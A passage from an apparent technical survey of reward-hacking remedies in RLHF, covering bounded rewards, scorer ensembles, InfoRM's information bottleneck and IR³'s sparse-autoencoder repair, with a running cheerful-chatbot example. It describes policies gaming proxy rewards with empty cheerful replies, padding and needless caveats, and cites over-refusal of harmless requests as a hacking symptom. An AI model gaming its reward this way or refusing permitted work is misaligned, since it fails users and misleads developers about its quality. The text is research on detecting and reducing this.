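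The reward models the researchers tested appeared to have light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, then searched directly for text with extreme scores. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have raised the reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain ordinary overoptimisation in such models. The researchers instead suspect that replies with large positive reward errors also tend to be worse.

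A politeness classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 can't produce an extreme score. For any reward in that range, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average reward to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 0.0003, the average can move by at most about 0.012. A similar limit applies to a judge that scores from 1 to 5. Training on the classifier's log-odds instead of its probability would remove this limit, because log-odds are unbounded.

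The limit needs to apply to each reply. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward would not solve the problem, because rare extreme replies could still easily raise that average.

A policy can lose relevance even when the attribute score is bounded and accurate. In the refund example, every cheerfulness score lies between 0 and 1 and is assumed to be correct, yet relevance still collapses under a light KL penalty. Bounding the score rules out one way for a KL penalty to fail, but the policy can still earn the highest score without answering the question.

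### Averaging several scorers

If a scorer's errors are partly random, averaging several scorers should cancel some of them. For $n$ scorers, the reward is

$$R_n(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i(x,y).$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this reduces reward hacking. For bounded rewards, they first show that the loss in true reward $r^*$ from training on a flawed reward $\tilde r$ is at most

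$$C_\beta\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(r^*)}\;\|r^* - \tilde r\|,$$

where the last factor is the root-mean-square error over the reference model's replies and $C_\beta$ is a constant that depends on the KL weight. They then assume that the scorers are independent draws whose average equals the true reward. The error of $R_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the bound on the loss. Cutting the bound in half takes four times as many scorers.

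The assumption fails for a style score. Let the true reward be $r^* = s + q$, where $s$ is cheerfulness and $q$ is relevance, and let each scorer measure only cheerfulness, with an independent error $\epsilon_i$ that averages zero. Then

$$R_n - r^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i - q.$$

The first term shrinks toward zero as scorers are added, but $q$ remains. In the refund example at $\beta = 0.05$, mean relevance approaches 0.17 as scorers are added, the same value as with a perfect cheerfulness score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave for future work the errors that all the scorers share.

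Combining scorers more cautiously doesn't help if they all measure the same thing. An ensemble can use its lowest score or subtract a penalty when its scores differ, but every cheerfulness scorer would still give the gleeful reply a high score. Taking the lower of a cheerfulness score and a relevance score works because it takes relevance into account. The gleeful reply then earns 0, the curt one 0.2, the breezy one 0.4 and the friendly one 0.6.

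### Filtering what the scorer uses

A reward model can also learn to ignore features that do not predict people's choices. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) pass each reply through a narrow internal representation before scoring it. Their model, InfoRM, is trained to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\,I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ the internal representation and $Y$ people's choice between two replies. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever helps predict the choice. The second penalises other information about the text, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty.

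GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained with InfoRM and policies trained on other reward models. On helpfulness prompts with Llama3-8B, the InfoRM policy won 37.3% of comparisons against a policy trained on the average of an ensemble, and lost 21.3%. On harmlessness prompts, it did slightly worse than a policy trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, winning 25.1% and losing 27.3%. The researchers found that some reward hacking remained on these prompts.

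They therefore added a penalty for unusual replies. If $s$ is a reply's internal representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the starting model's replies, the penalty is proportional to

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

With this penalty, the policy won 42.1% of the harmlessness comparisons against the KL-penalised model and lost 18.8%. The share of replies with unusually large distances also serves as a warning sign. It rose sharply when reward hacking began, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

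For a style reward, the filter could make the omission of relevance worse. If the training labels record which of two replies is more cheerful, relevance doesn't help predict the label, so the model learns to discard it. The distance penalty then can't detect an irrelevant reply unless the model keeps some information about relevance. The penalty could still discourage extreme cheerfulness, because the gleeful reply would be unusual on that scale.

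### Removing shortcuts after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward. It trains a new reward model to pick out that policy's reply from a set that also contains four replies from the model before reinforcement learning. The new reward model's scores therefore reflect what reinforcement learning made more likely. The method does not need the original reward model.

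They then split the new score into many small features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active features:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c.$$

Each $f_i$ measures how strongly a feature is present, $\omega_i$ is its effect on the score, and $c$ is a constant. The researchers collect examples of known reward hacking and look for features that raise the score unusually much in those examples. In a test on length bias, they found 22 such features, including redundant restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists.

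One of their four repairs retrains the policy on the clean features minus a penalty for the suspect ones:

$$\hat R_{\text{clean}}(x,y) - \eta\,\hat R_{\text{hack}}(x,y).$$

In a test with a known gold reward, this repair cut the gap between the proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.42 for a KL penalty and 1.08 for InfoRM. In another test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. A second repair, which caps the suspect part of the score and uses a self-adjusting multiplier like the one for relevance, performed about as well.

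The method works only after training and needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so a developer must already know what the fault looks like. For a cheerful chatbot, such examples could help remove the effect of exclamation marks and empty endearments on the reward.

Removing those shortcuts wouldn't by itself reward relevance. But because the reconstructed score reflects how the policy changed, a policy that learned to give empty replies might have features linked to emptiness. A developer could label irrelevant replies as faults and try to penalise those features. Beigi and colleagues tested only length bias, excessive refusals and an artificial proxy, so it is unknown whether this would work for irrelevant replies.

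### Comparisons on dialogue

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show that an unmodified reward is a poor choice for long training, but their rankings of the remedies differ. WARM easily beat the starting model in the tests by Fu and colleagues, but it lost to InfoRM on all four language models in the tests by Miao and colleagues. Clipping the reward helped slightly in the *IR³* experiments but failed completely in the PAR experiments, where the clipping limits could rise during training. No single test compares PAR, the ensembles, InfoRM and *IR³*.

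These three studies used general preference rewards or artificial proxies for them and judged replies mainly by overall quality, so their rankings may not hold for a reward that measures only cheerfulness.

Evidence on adding rewards is more limited for dialogue. *MO-GRPO* tested its normalisation on simple choice problems, translation and instruction following. Mohsin and colleagues mainly compared their models with the originals, so they did not show how much better five rewards are than one overall sycophancy score. None of these studies uses the same style reward to compare a fixed weight, a minimum for relevance and a pass-or-fail score, with relevance measured at equal levels of style.
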